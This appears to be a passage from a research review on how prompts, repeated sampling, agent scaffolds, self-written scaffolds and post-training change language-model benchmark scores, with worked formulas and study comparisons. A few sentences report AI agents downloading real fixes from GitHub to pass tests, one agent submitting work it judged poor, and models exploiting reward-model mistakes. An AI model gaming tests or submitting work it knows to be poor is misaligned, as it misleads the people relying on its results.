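
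Any optimiser of this sort also picks lucky prompts. Suppose it scores k candidates on the same n validation tasks and keeps the best. Even if none is really better than the original, the winner will appear better by roughly

σ × √(2 ln k) / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score from task to task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.18, so luck alone could account for about 3.8 points. The apparent gain was 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions. SkillOpt, another optimiser in the same study, raised Qwen's validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points and then lowered its test score by 3.2.

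Other tests of GEPA are just as uneven. *p1* (2026) introduces a newer optimiser that learns from a small selection of the training questions. It clearly improved results on varied reasoning problems where GEPA scored close to the unoptimised model, though it was less effective at instruction following. Base models may need only a few words at the start of the reply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), short openings found without an answer key beat those that GEPA found with one. That comparison covers two models, with one GEPA run each.

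*HALLMARK* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a good prompt can replace a better model. Optimising the prompt with GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, better at checking citations, but it still did worse than frontier models with the default prompt. Nobody optimised the prompt for the frontier models, and the gap would probably be wider if they had optimised prompts too.

### Many attempts at one problem

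Another way to spend computation is to ask the same question again. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten attempts, 87% with a hundred and about 99% with 256.

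The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a benchmark average in it can be very misleading. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt of solving half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is also 2%, but 256 attempts on each task raise its score to 50%, and even a million attempts would not raise it further.

Real attempts are often much alike, too. In the programming tests in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026), GPT-4o solved 43.4% of the problems on the first attempt and 44.5% within three. If it had had a 43.4% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 82% within three. Evidently it solved nearly the same problems every time. Rudyk and colleagues had set the randomness of its output low, which makes attempts more similar.

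Optimising a prompt may improve a model's first attempt but leave less to gain from repeated attempts, because the attempts become less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a prompt optimised with GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's play at tic-tac-toe, but the number of distinct games in 200 against one opponent fell from 96 to 6.

A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can identify a correct attempt. Tests can identify a working patch for the invoicing bug, but a question about tax law has no such tests.

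Majority voting is the simplest substitute. With p = 0.02, the right answer turns up about five times in 256 attempts. If the same wrong answer turns up in 30% of them, it gets about 77 votes, and more attempts make it more likely to win. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one but the model sometimes gets it wrong.

A verifier, usually a second model that scores each solution, can pick out a rare right answer only if it seldom accepts wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of the 256 attempts, it accepts about five right answers and twelve or thirteen wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 29% chance of being right, compared with 2% for a single unverified attempt and a 99% chance that at least one of the 256 is right. More attempts don't raise the 29%, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion.

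Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found this limit in *Large Language Monkeys*. They let an open coding model attempt each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software benchmark, up to 250 times. The share of problems with at least one correct patch rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. More than 95% of mathematics problems had at least one right answer within 10,000 attempts. But choosing answers by voting or with verifiers stopped improving results after a few hundred attempts, so most of the later successes were of no practical use.

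In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell and colleagues (2024) studied when such computation can replace a larger model. They gave a small model extra computation on competition mathematics and compared it with a model 14 times its size, at equal total compute. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems where it already had some success, but on the hardest problems the computation was better spent on pre-training. This is consistent with the formula, since multiplying the attempts achieves very little when p is close to zero.

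The computation can also go into one long attempt. Nori and colleagues prompted o1-preview either to answer quickly or to take its time, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of reasoning tokens. Later results are less consistent. In *SEER* (2025), a request for brevity shortened the reasoning of most models on two coding tests, and in several cases accuracy stayed level or improved. The GEPA prompt for DeepSeek cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727 while accuracy went up. Longer reasoning probably helps where a model would otherwise stop too early, and adds little on problems it can already solve. The model also has to be able to use the extra length, which GPT-4o apparently could not in Epoch AI's prompting experiment.

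### Medprompt and o1-preview

The best-documented comparison between prompting and a better model comes from medical exams. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft combined most of the methods above in a procedure called Medprompt. For each exam question, Medprompt searches a database for similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt as examples. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for these examples, and the researchers discarded any explanation that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4's explanations were more detailed than those of human experts and worked better. The model then answers the question several times, with the options in a different order each time in case it favours a particular position, such as the first. Medprompt selects the most common answer.

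MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The original GPT-4 scored 78.9% with the question alone, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five examples. Medprompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 90.2%, roughly halving its errors without any medical fine-tuning. o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 96.0% with the question alone and cost less to run on the test than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

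Nori and colleagues, who include the developers of Medprompt, tested whether o1-preview had memorised the questions by using 275 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training text ended. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7% and o1-preview scored 98.2%. Medprompt still led on one of the benchmarks, a test of clinical knowledge, scoring 95.8% to o1-preview's 93.6%.

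The parts of Medprompt had mixed effects on o1-preview. Including five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score. A more detailed task description helped slightly, and voting among several answers helped on every benchmark. These results make sense because training had already taught the model to reason step by step, but a single chain of thought can still go wrong by chance.

o1-preview probably shares its base model with GPT-4o, which scored 84.4% on MedQA with the question alone and about 92% with Medprompt. If so, o1-preview's score of 96% is little evidence of what new base models add. It shows instead that further training of an existing base can provide most of the gain that used to require an elaborate prompt, plus some more. The size of that additional gain is hard to judge because some MedQA questions are mislabelled or ambiguous, and 96% may be close to the highest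 meaningful score.

Medprompt might still have been a reasonable choice for a hospital with a limited budget. GPT-4o with a few examples reached 88% accuracy, and running the whole test cost about $5. Using Medprompt with GPT-4o raised accuracy to 92% and cost about $50. Using o1-preview with five votes per question reached 96% and cost about $500.

### Do prompting gains fade?

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, goes further and claims that good prompts become harmful as models improve, which the paper calls the Prompting Inversion. Khan tested three prompts on GSM8K: the bare question, the question with a request to think step by step, and a prompt called Sculpting, which told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use common sense or any information outside the problem.

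| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Sculpting | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The strict rules kept GPT-4o from reading too much into problems. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice. GPT-5 did not need the rules and sometimes applied them too literally. When a problem described one phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, GPT-5 calculated the first phone's age as three years instead of two.

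The examples are plausible, but the evidence for an inversion is weak. GPT-4o's better score with Sculpting rests on four problems out of 100, with one run each, which could easily be chance. The GPT-5 result is more solid, resting on 31 problems out of 1,317, but scores on the benchmark are so close to perfect that a few errors in the answer key would matter. It is also unclear which model Khan tested, because the identifier in the paper is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The paper's title doesn't fit its results either, because a simple request to think step by step still cut the errors on the full test from 79 to 48.

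Rudyk and colleagues compared older and newer models more systematically, on 195 programming tasks. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the number of tasks solved by about 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 3% for GPT-4o. The trend was reversed in the Qwen family, where the examples hurt Qwen2 and slightly helped Qwen2.5. A prompt that also included examples of faulty reasoning to avoid raised GPT-4o's total by about 9%, slightly more than it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These percentages are relative changes, and the 10% gain amounts to only eight tasks. None of the six models tested is a reasoning model.

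A prompt that specifies what counts as a good answer can still help stronger models. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) asked models to check a supplied document for gaps and conflicts with what they already knew, and to rely on the document. On 100 questions about such documents, the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 88.3% to 93.3%. The preprint comes from a company that develops the method, and Gemini was one of the three models that graded the answers. Yaron et al. also claim a gain of 11.8 points for GPT-4o, but this appears to compare a score on 100 questions with a baseline on 500. The baseline on the same 100 questions was 78%, which makes the gain about 7 points.

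On this evidence, gains from prompts that tell a model how to work fade fastest. Models now learn to reason in steps during training, so instructions to do so add less, and examples of such reasoning can make results worse. Information about the particular task should stay useful for longer, because training cannot provide details such as which format an answer key uses or whether a client wants the model to follow a document that contradicts common knowledge. DeepSeek's gain from GEPA came largely from this kind of information.

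It is less clear whether a prompt for one model will suit the next. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised directly on that model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked very well on that model but did not transfer reliably to others. They raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt on both of the paper's benchmarks. The published scores all match fractions with a denominator of 36, so the tests may have been very small.

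## How much do tools and scaffolds add?

Tools let a model open code files and run tests itself. Results differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. In some experiments a better scaffold nearly doubled a model's score, while in others replacing a minimal scaffold with a commercial product made no measurable difference. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

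### From a tool call to an agent

A language model only produces text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. To read the invoice module, the model writes something like `read_file(path="invoices.py")`. The scaffold checks this request, reads the file, adds its contents to the end of the text and runs the model again. Toolformer learned to write such calls through fine-tuning, and current models learn to do so in post-training.

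An agent repeats this cycle. In the simplest design, ReAct (Yao et al., 2022), the model writes some reasoning and makes a tool call, the scaffold returns the result, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. If the first patch for the invoicing bug breaks the monthly totals, the test output shows the error and the model can correct it, whereas a model that answers only once would have submitted the broken patch.

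The loop therefore mainly repairs errors that the model can recognise once it sees their consequences. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on command-line and professional tasks, models start almost all repairs themselves. The outcome often depends on whether the scaffold returns the failure as feedback the model can use.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to provide such feedback. In its scaffold, a failed tool call returns an error message to the model instead of crashing the program. After each edit to a Python file, an automatic check reports syntax errors and undefined names, so the model can fix them before it uses a turn to run the tests. The scaffold also rejects edits to files the model hasn't read, and sends a reminder if the model keeps repeating the same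 call. Fan and colleagues left these safeguards on throughout their experiments, so they did not measure how much each one adds.

Long loops are expensive because the model keeps nothing between calls, and the scaffold has to send the whole history again every turn. Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions take P tokens and each turn adds t tokens to the history. Over n turns, the model then processes roughly

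nP + t × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of n, so twice as many turns means about four times as much repeated history. Eventually the history may also exceed the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

### What the other parts repair

Context compaction prevents that overflow. The fullest version that Fan and colleagues tested sets two limits on the length of the history. When the history passes the lower limit, the scaffold moves bulky old tool outputs to files and leaves short stubs in their place. If the history is still above the upper limit, the model summarises the oldest turns. The task description and the latest turns stay word for word. The files serve as a memory that the model can read with a tool call.

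Across four models and context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, compaction helped most when the window was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending early. The models rarely used the memory tool, and accuracy with it was no better than when the scaffold discarded the old outputs.

Planning tools address a different problem, which is losing track of the task. The model keeps a to-do list, and the scaffold shows it the current version every turn. Fan and colleagues found that this kept weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, which raised their success rate. The list left stronger models about as accurate, but they wasted less effort checking finished work. A plan can also do harm. When METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model once found at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

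Other scaffolds are designed to catch bad actions before they happen. In METR's Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. Each role is filled by calls to a language model, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. This applies the verifier idea from the previous section to every step instead of to the final answer. It's most useful where mistakes are hard to undo, and it requires several model calls per action.

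A subagent is a separate run of the model with an empty history and a narrower job, such as finding every place where the program uses invoices. It returns a short report, which keeps the details of the search out of the main agent's history.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They used ProgramBench, where the agent gets a working program and has to write source code from scratch that behaves the same way. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.1%. The table shows the change from these scores in percentage points.

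| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| With file tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| With task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| With context compaction | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| With all parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode, a full open-source product | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The useful subagents had jobs such as examining the original program's behaviour or comparing it with the copy's. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design or test writing, made the results worse. In failed runs, Hu and colleagues found that some agents spent too long on small experiments with the original program, while others began writing after hardly any. On jq, a tool for processing data files, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all parts together, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On the calendar program calcurse,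 the number of times the agent ran the original rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

Compaction had helped Fan and colleagues' agents but lowered these scores, probably because there was little overflow to prevent here. Without compaction, Qwen processed an average of about 38,000 tokens per turn, well under the scaffold's budget of 350,000. Compaction still replaced long tool outputs with short previews, and Hu and colleagues think the agents later needed the missing details.

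### One model in different scaffolds

The large effect people often quote comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. It solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public leaderboard entry known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%.

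Pimpale and colleagues did not run the second system. They attribute the gap to extra inference compute and to knowledge of the benchmark built into the best scaffolds, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. Their agent already had tools, so the 29 points measure what tuning added to a simple agent, and some of the gain presumably came from using more computation on each task.

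They also predicted that simple scaffolds would reach 54% by January 2026 and the best ones 87%. Simple scaffolds improved faster than predicted. In leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected, mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, scored 67.6% with Claude 4 Opus, a model from May 2025.

METR reported a much smaller effect in February 2026. Many readers had suspected that its time horizons were too low because it used general-purpose scaffolds instead of the products that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR therefore compared its measurements in ReAct and Triframe with runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

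METR tested whether the differences were more than chance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or roughly half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which if anything favours Triframe, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

The products may have been at a disadvantage. People mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though there was no user to respond. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the variant OpenAI had trained for Codex. Claude Code's result seems unlikely to be due to a shortage of tokens, because quadrupling its token budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

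Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success but very large ones in reported tokens. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
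| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Each task is worth two points, so even the eight-point gap is only four tasks. But the scaffolds failed in different ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. Although the success rates are similar, a user would have to check OpenHands's work more carefully.

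Small differences like these need to be compared with the variation from rerunning the same system. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite work in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated at least some of the runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median case. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

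No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, the three scaffolds' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But 45 tasks are too few to detect small effects. Liu and Han calculate that even a 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. In a larger test of four of the models on 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

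### Why the results disagree

A large gain can come almost entirely from a weak baseline. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected the general-purpose agent OpenClaw to 350 software tasks in two ways, using the same model, GLM 5.1, both times. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks with a bare connection and 71.2% with a full one. The bare version failed mostly because 69.1% of its patches could not be applied to the code. The full connection reported the agent's changes to the benchmark, so it would be odd to describe the 52-point gain as an increase in the system's ability to repair software.

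Even with a proper connection, scores can differ a good deal between scaffolds. On the same benchmark, GLM 5.1 scored between 62.9% and 73.1% across seven scaffolds. Qwen 3.6-flash, a weaker model on these tasks, scored 62.8% in Hermes Agent and 38.5% in GenericAgent. This is hard to dismiss as random variation, and it suggests that Liu and Han found near-ties partly because they chose three scaffolds that all work well for coding.

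How closely a scaffold fits the benchmark matters too. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in four general scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and in each benchmark's reference agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the reference agent scored 67.1% and the four scaffolds scored between 65.3% and 68.7%. On WebShop, where the agent shops on a simulated website, the reference agent scored 47.8% and the four scaffolds scored between 57.0% and 66.2%. Testing on only one of these benchmarks could therefore make the choice of scaffold seem either unimportant or very important.

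Depending on the task, a stronger model can benefit more or less from a scaffold than a weaker one. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests bug repair, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Bug repair usually involves small edits and a familiar procedure that strong models have probably already learned. Writing a whole program requires coordinating work for longer, and a weak model apparently can't make much use of the scaffold's extra features.

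Scaffolds also have to suit the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds in Liu and Han's study by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. OpenCode limited the length of each response and did not ask the model to continue after reaching the limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Training can tie a model even more closely to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when used in another.

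A better scaffold does not necessarily give the model new abilities. Toolformer's calculator did give GPT-J one, because GPT-J was bad at arithmetic. But an agent with a command line can already search, edit and test files, so dedicated tools for these jobs may add only convenience. Fan and colleagues found that such tools helped models that were weak at writing shell commands, while stronger models did about as well with the command line alone, at lower cost.

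Liu and Han tested this more directly by removing tools from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 normally solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It stayed within one task of that range without the file-editing tools, since it could edit files from the shell. The same was true without the shell, although it then presumably couldn't run the tests. With neither, it could not have changed the code. Adding up the losses from removing each separately would therefore suggest that they contribute almost nothing, even though the agent needs at least one of them.

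Internet access can raise a score by letting a model download the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Zheng and colleagues removed later versions of the code that some test environments contained by accident. If one scaffold can reach the answers in such ways and another can't, comparing their scores will measure that difference in access.

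A scaffold can affect token use much more than accuracy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice among three models 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. But Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) tested 35 successive releases of a scaffold with the same model, and the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality.

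The 40-fold difference in Vats and Golev's study is probably too high, though. Their totals for OpenCode and OpenHands include repeated text that the provider has cached, but Goose's total probably leaves out most of the text it resends. Goose reports no breakdown, and its total with Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is barely enough for the instructions and tool descriptions, let alone the history. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it compares totals, but the totals don't seem to cover the same kinds of text.

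Token counts are also a poor guide to price, because providers charge less for cached text. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cached token costs 3.3% of the normal input price. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found that, with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

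A minimal scaffold doesn't necessarily use the fewest tokens, either. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions every turn, and mini-SWE-agent sends only 800, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 turns in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each turn added 500 tokens to the history in both, the formula above would give about 4.4 million tokens for Claude Code and 5.0 million for mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens with this model in the actual runs.

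### Scaffolds that models write

A scaffold is ordinary software, so a coding agent can rewrite it. GEPA improves prompts by trial and error, and newer methods let a model change the whole program, including the tools, the memory and the rules for stopping.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. A coding agent, the optimiser, receives the code of a small target agent and tries to improve it. The target agent's model, the environment and the scoring stay fixed. The optimiser can see full transcripts and individual results for a set of development tasks, but only the average score for a set of validation tasks. It can run the equivalent of four full passes over each set, so it has to choose carefully which changes to try. At the end it picks one version, and a separate server runs that version three times on test tasks the optimiser has never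 seen.

The benchmark reports the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the original agent scored 34.1%. Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, achieved a gain of 0.63, which corresponds to a score of about 75.6%. The next table converts the gains on three tasks in the same way and compares Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest optimiser overall.

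| Task for the target agent | Original scaffold | Rewritten by Claude Opus 5 | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1% | 75.6% | 43.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46.2% | 72.0% | 47.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 24.1% | 46.1% | 27.1% |

The target agent's weights are the same across each row. A gain of 41 points on OfficeQA is very large for a change of software, but Ursekar and colleagues deliberately left the original scaffolds untuned. Those scaffolds performed about as well as the weakest open-source ones in the comparison, or worse. On a fourth task, the original scaffold was a stub that didn't work, so the optimiser had to build an agent.

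The choice of optimiser model mattered more than the scaffold the optimiser worked in. Changing the model moved the gain by 0.142 on average, while switching between OpenCode and the developer's own product moved it by 0.079. Newer models also tended to write better scaffolds. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Over five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and sometimes fell from one release to the next. When better software seems to improve an old model's results, part of the gain may therefore come from the new model that wrote the software.

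More successful optimisers tried changing more parts of the scaffold, such as the prompt, the step limit and the way it extracts answers. Only 7 of 111 runs requested the detailed transcripts of failures, and reading them did not seem to help. These are correlations, and an optimiser that makes more changes of any kind will also change more parts. The best validation score usually exceeded the final test score, as it did for the lucky prompts in the previous section, and one optimiser submitted the original scaffold after making seven edits.

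HarnessFlow, a system from Hong and colleagues, organises the search differently. It starts from a benchmark's reference agent and keeps every working version in a tree. For each new attempt, it picks one of the five best versions, favouring those with high scores and those it has seldom revised. A coding agent then rewrites that version using a library of reusable parts and the code, scores and transcripts of all earlier attempts. After 15 attempts, the version with the best validation score is evaluated on separate test tasks. All the scores below are for GPT-5.4-mini.

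| Benchmark | Reference agent | Codex | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.8% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| TAU2-bench | 64.0% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| AppWorld | 72.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.1% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 72.4% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 28.3% | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| Average | 58.6% | 64.8% | 69.5% |

HarnessFlow's scaffolds beat the reference agents by 10.9 points on average, but beat Codex by only 4.7. Some of that 4.7-point lead must come from specialization, because Codex is a single product for all kinds of programming, while HarnessFlow produced a separate scaffold for each benchmark after practising on 92 to 105 similar tasks. The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is still notable because none of the hand-built scaffolds did much better than the reference agent there. The finished scaffolds cost 41% as much to run as Codex on average,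 not counting the search that produced them.

Automatic search doesn't always make up for a poor starting point. Zheng and colleagues used an earlier method, Meta-Harness, to improve GenericAgent, their weakest scaffold with GLM 5.1. Its score rose from 62.9% to 65.7%, and the cost of running all 350 tasks from $86 to $190. The best hand-built scaffold, Hermes Agent, scored 73.1% for $389.

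## How much does further training of the same base model add?

Post-training can also improve results a great deal without a new base model. Lambert reports in Interconnects that his team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 on the team's own tests while leaving the pre-training mostly unchanged. Reasoning training has brought larger gains, but much of the benefit depends on longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

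### What the model learns from

Supervised fine-tuning works like pre-training on a much smaller, better chosen set of text. The developer collects requests with good responses, such as bug reports with the patches that fixed them, and trains the model to imitate the responses by predicting them token by token. Sometimes a stronger model generates the responses, in which case fine-tuning is a form of distillation.

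For preference training, people only need to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the older version, a second network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer version trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both can teach qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact, though in the older version the language model may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

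Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with a program that compares a number with the answer key or runs a patch against the tests. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can practise on any problem with a known answer. However, many tasks have no such check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which proposes learning from demonstrations instead, describes verifiable rewards as limited to fields like mathematics and competitive programming.

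Developers may also continue pre-training on selected text before any of this, the "mid-training" mentioned earlier. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), one model scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified with mid-training and 61.2% without it, after the same fine-tuning. The lead remained after 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but this was a single run, too short to show whether mid-training helps a model gain more from reinforcement learning.

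### One update, step by step

The most common algorithm for training on checkable answers is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Suppose the model writes eight patches for the invoicing bug and two of them pass the tests. Each passing patch gets a reward r of 1 and each failing patch gets 0. GRPO then compares every patch with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

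The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a passing patch gets an advantage A of +1.73 and a failing one gets −0.58. For each patch, the algorithm computes a small change to the weights that would make the model more likely to write exactly that text again. It multiplies each change by the patch's advantage, averages the results over the group and applies the average to the weights. The two passing patches become more likely and the six failing ones less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of problems, and the updated model writes new patches each time.

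A success counts for more when it is rare, so if only one patch in eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. But the reward applies to the whole response, so if the reasoning that led to a passing patch included a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

If all eight patches fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it has the most to learn from problems it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

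### How large is the gain from reasoning training?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for the early reasoning models. It took the non-reasoning models of one developer and fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that gives the benchmark score for a given amount of pre-training compute. In its simplest form, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln C)),

where s is the score, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted to the data. Epoch AI then ran the curve backwards. It looked up how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model it took to be the reasoning model's predecessor.

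For example, if ten times the compute raises ordinary models' scores from 50% to 73%, a reasoning model that scores 73% has a CEG of 10. If it scored 88%, its CEG would be 100. A difference of a few points can change the CEG severalfold, especially where scores rise slowly with compute.

On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, o1 has a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o by this method. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics, for several OpenAI models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it treated as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. A gain of that size is plausibly more than the Transformer design contributed on these benchmarks.

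The estimates are rough. Epoch AI had too little data to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and it had to guess which models were pairs. Some models may have been trained on the test questions. The curve also ignores other improvements in pre-training, which may have made the gain from reasoning look too small. For very high scores, the implied pre-training run would be impossible because there isn't enough text.

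Gains also varied by task. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had results from both kinds of model, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or on one test of creative writing. The 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning fails to help in ordinary use, because benchmark questions tend to have short, checkable answers, like the questions used in reasoning training.

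### Who pays for longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be roughly divided between training and longer thinking. Epoch AI compared both settings with the older model and found that the two factors contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, equal contributions to a tenfold gain would be about threefold each.

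The philosopher Toby Ord objects that this gives training too much credit. Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training also came from longer answers. Ord used the same data to estimate what the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one. The table shows how he splits the gain, in percentage points.

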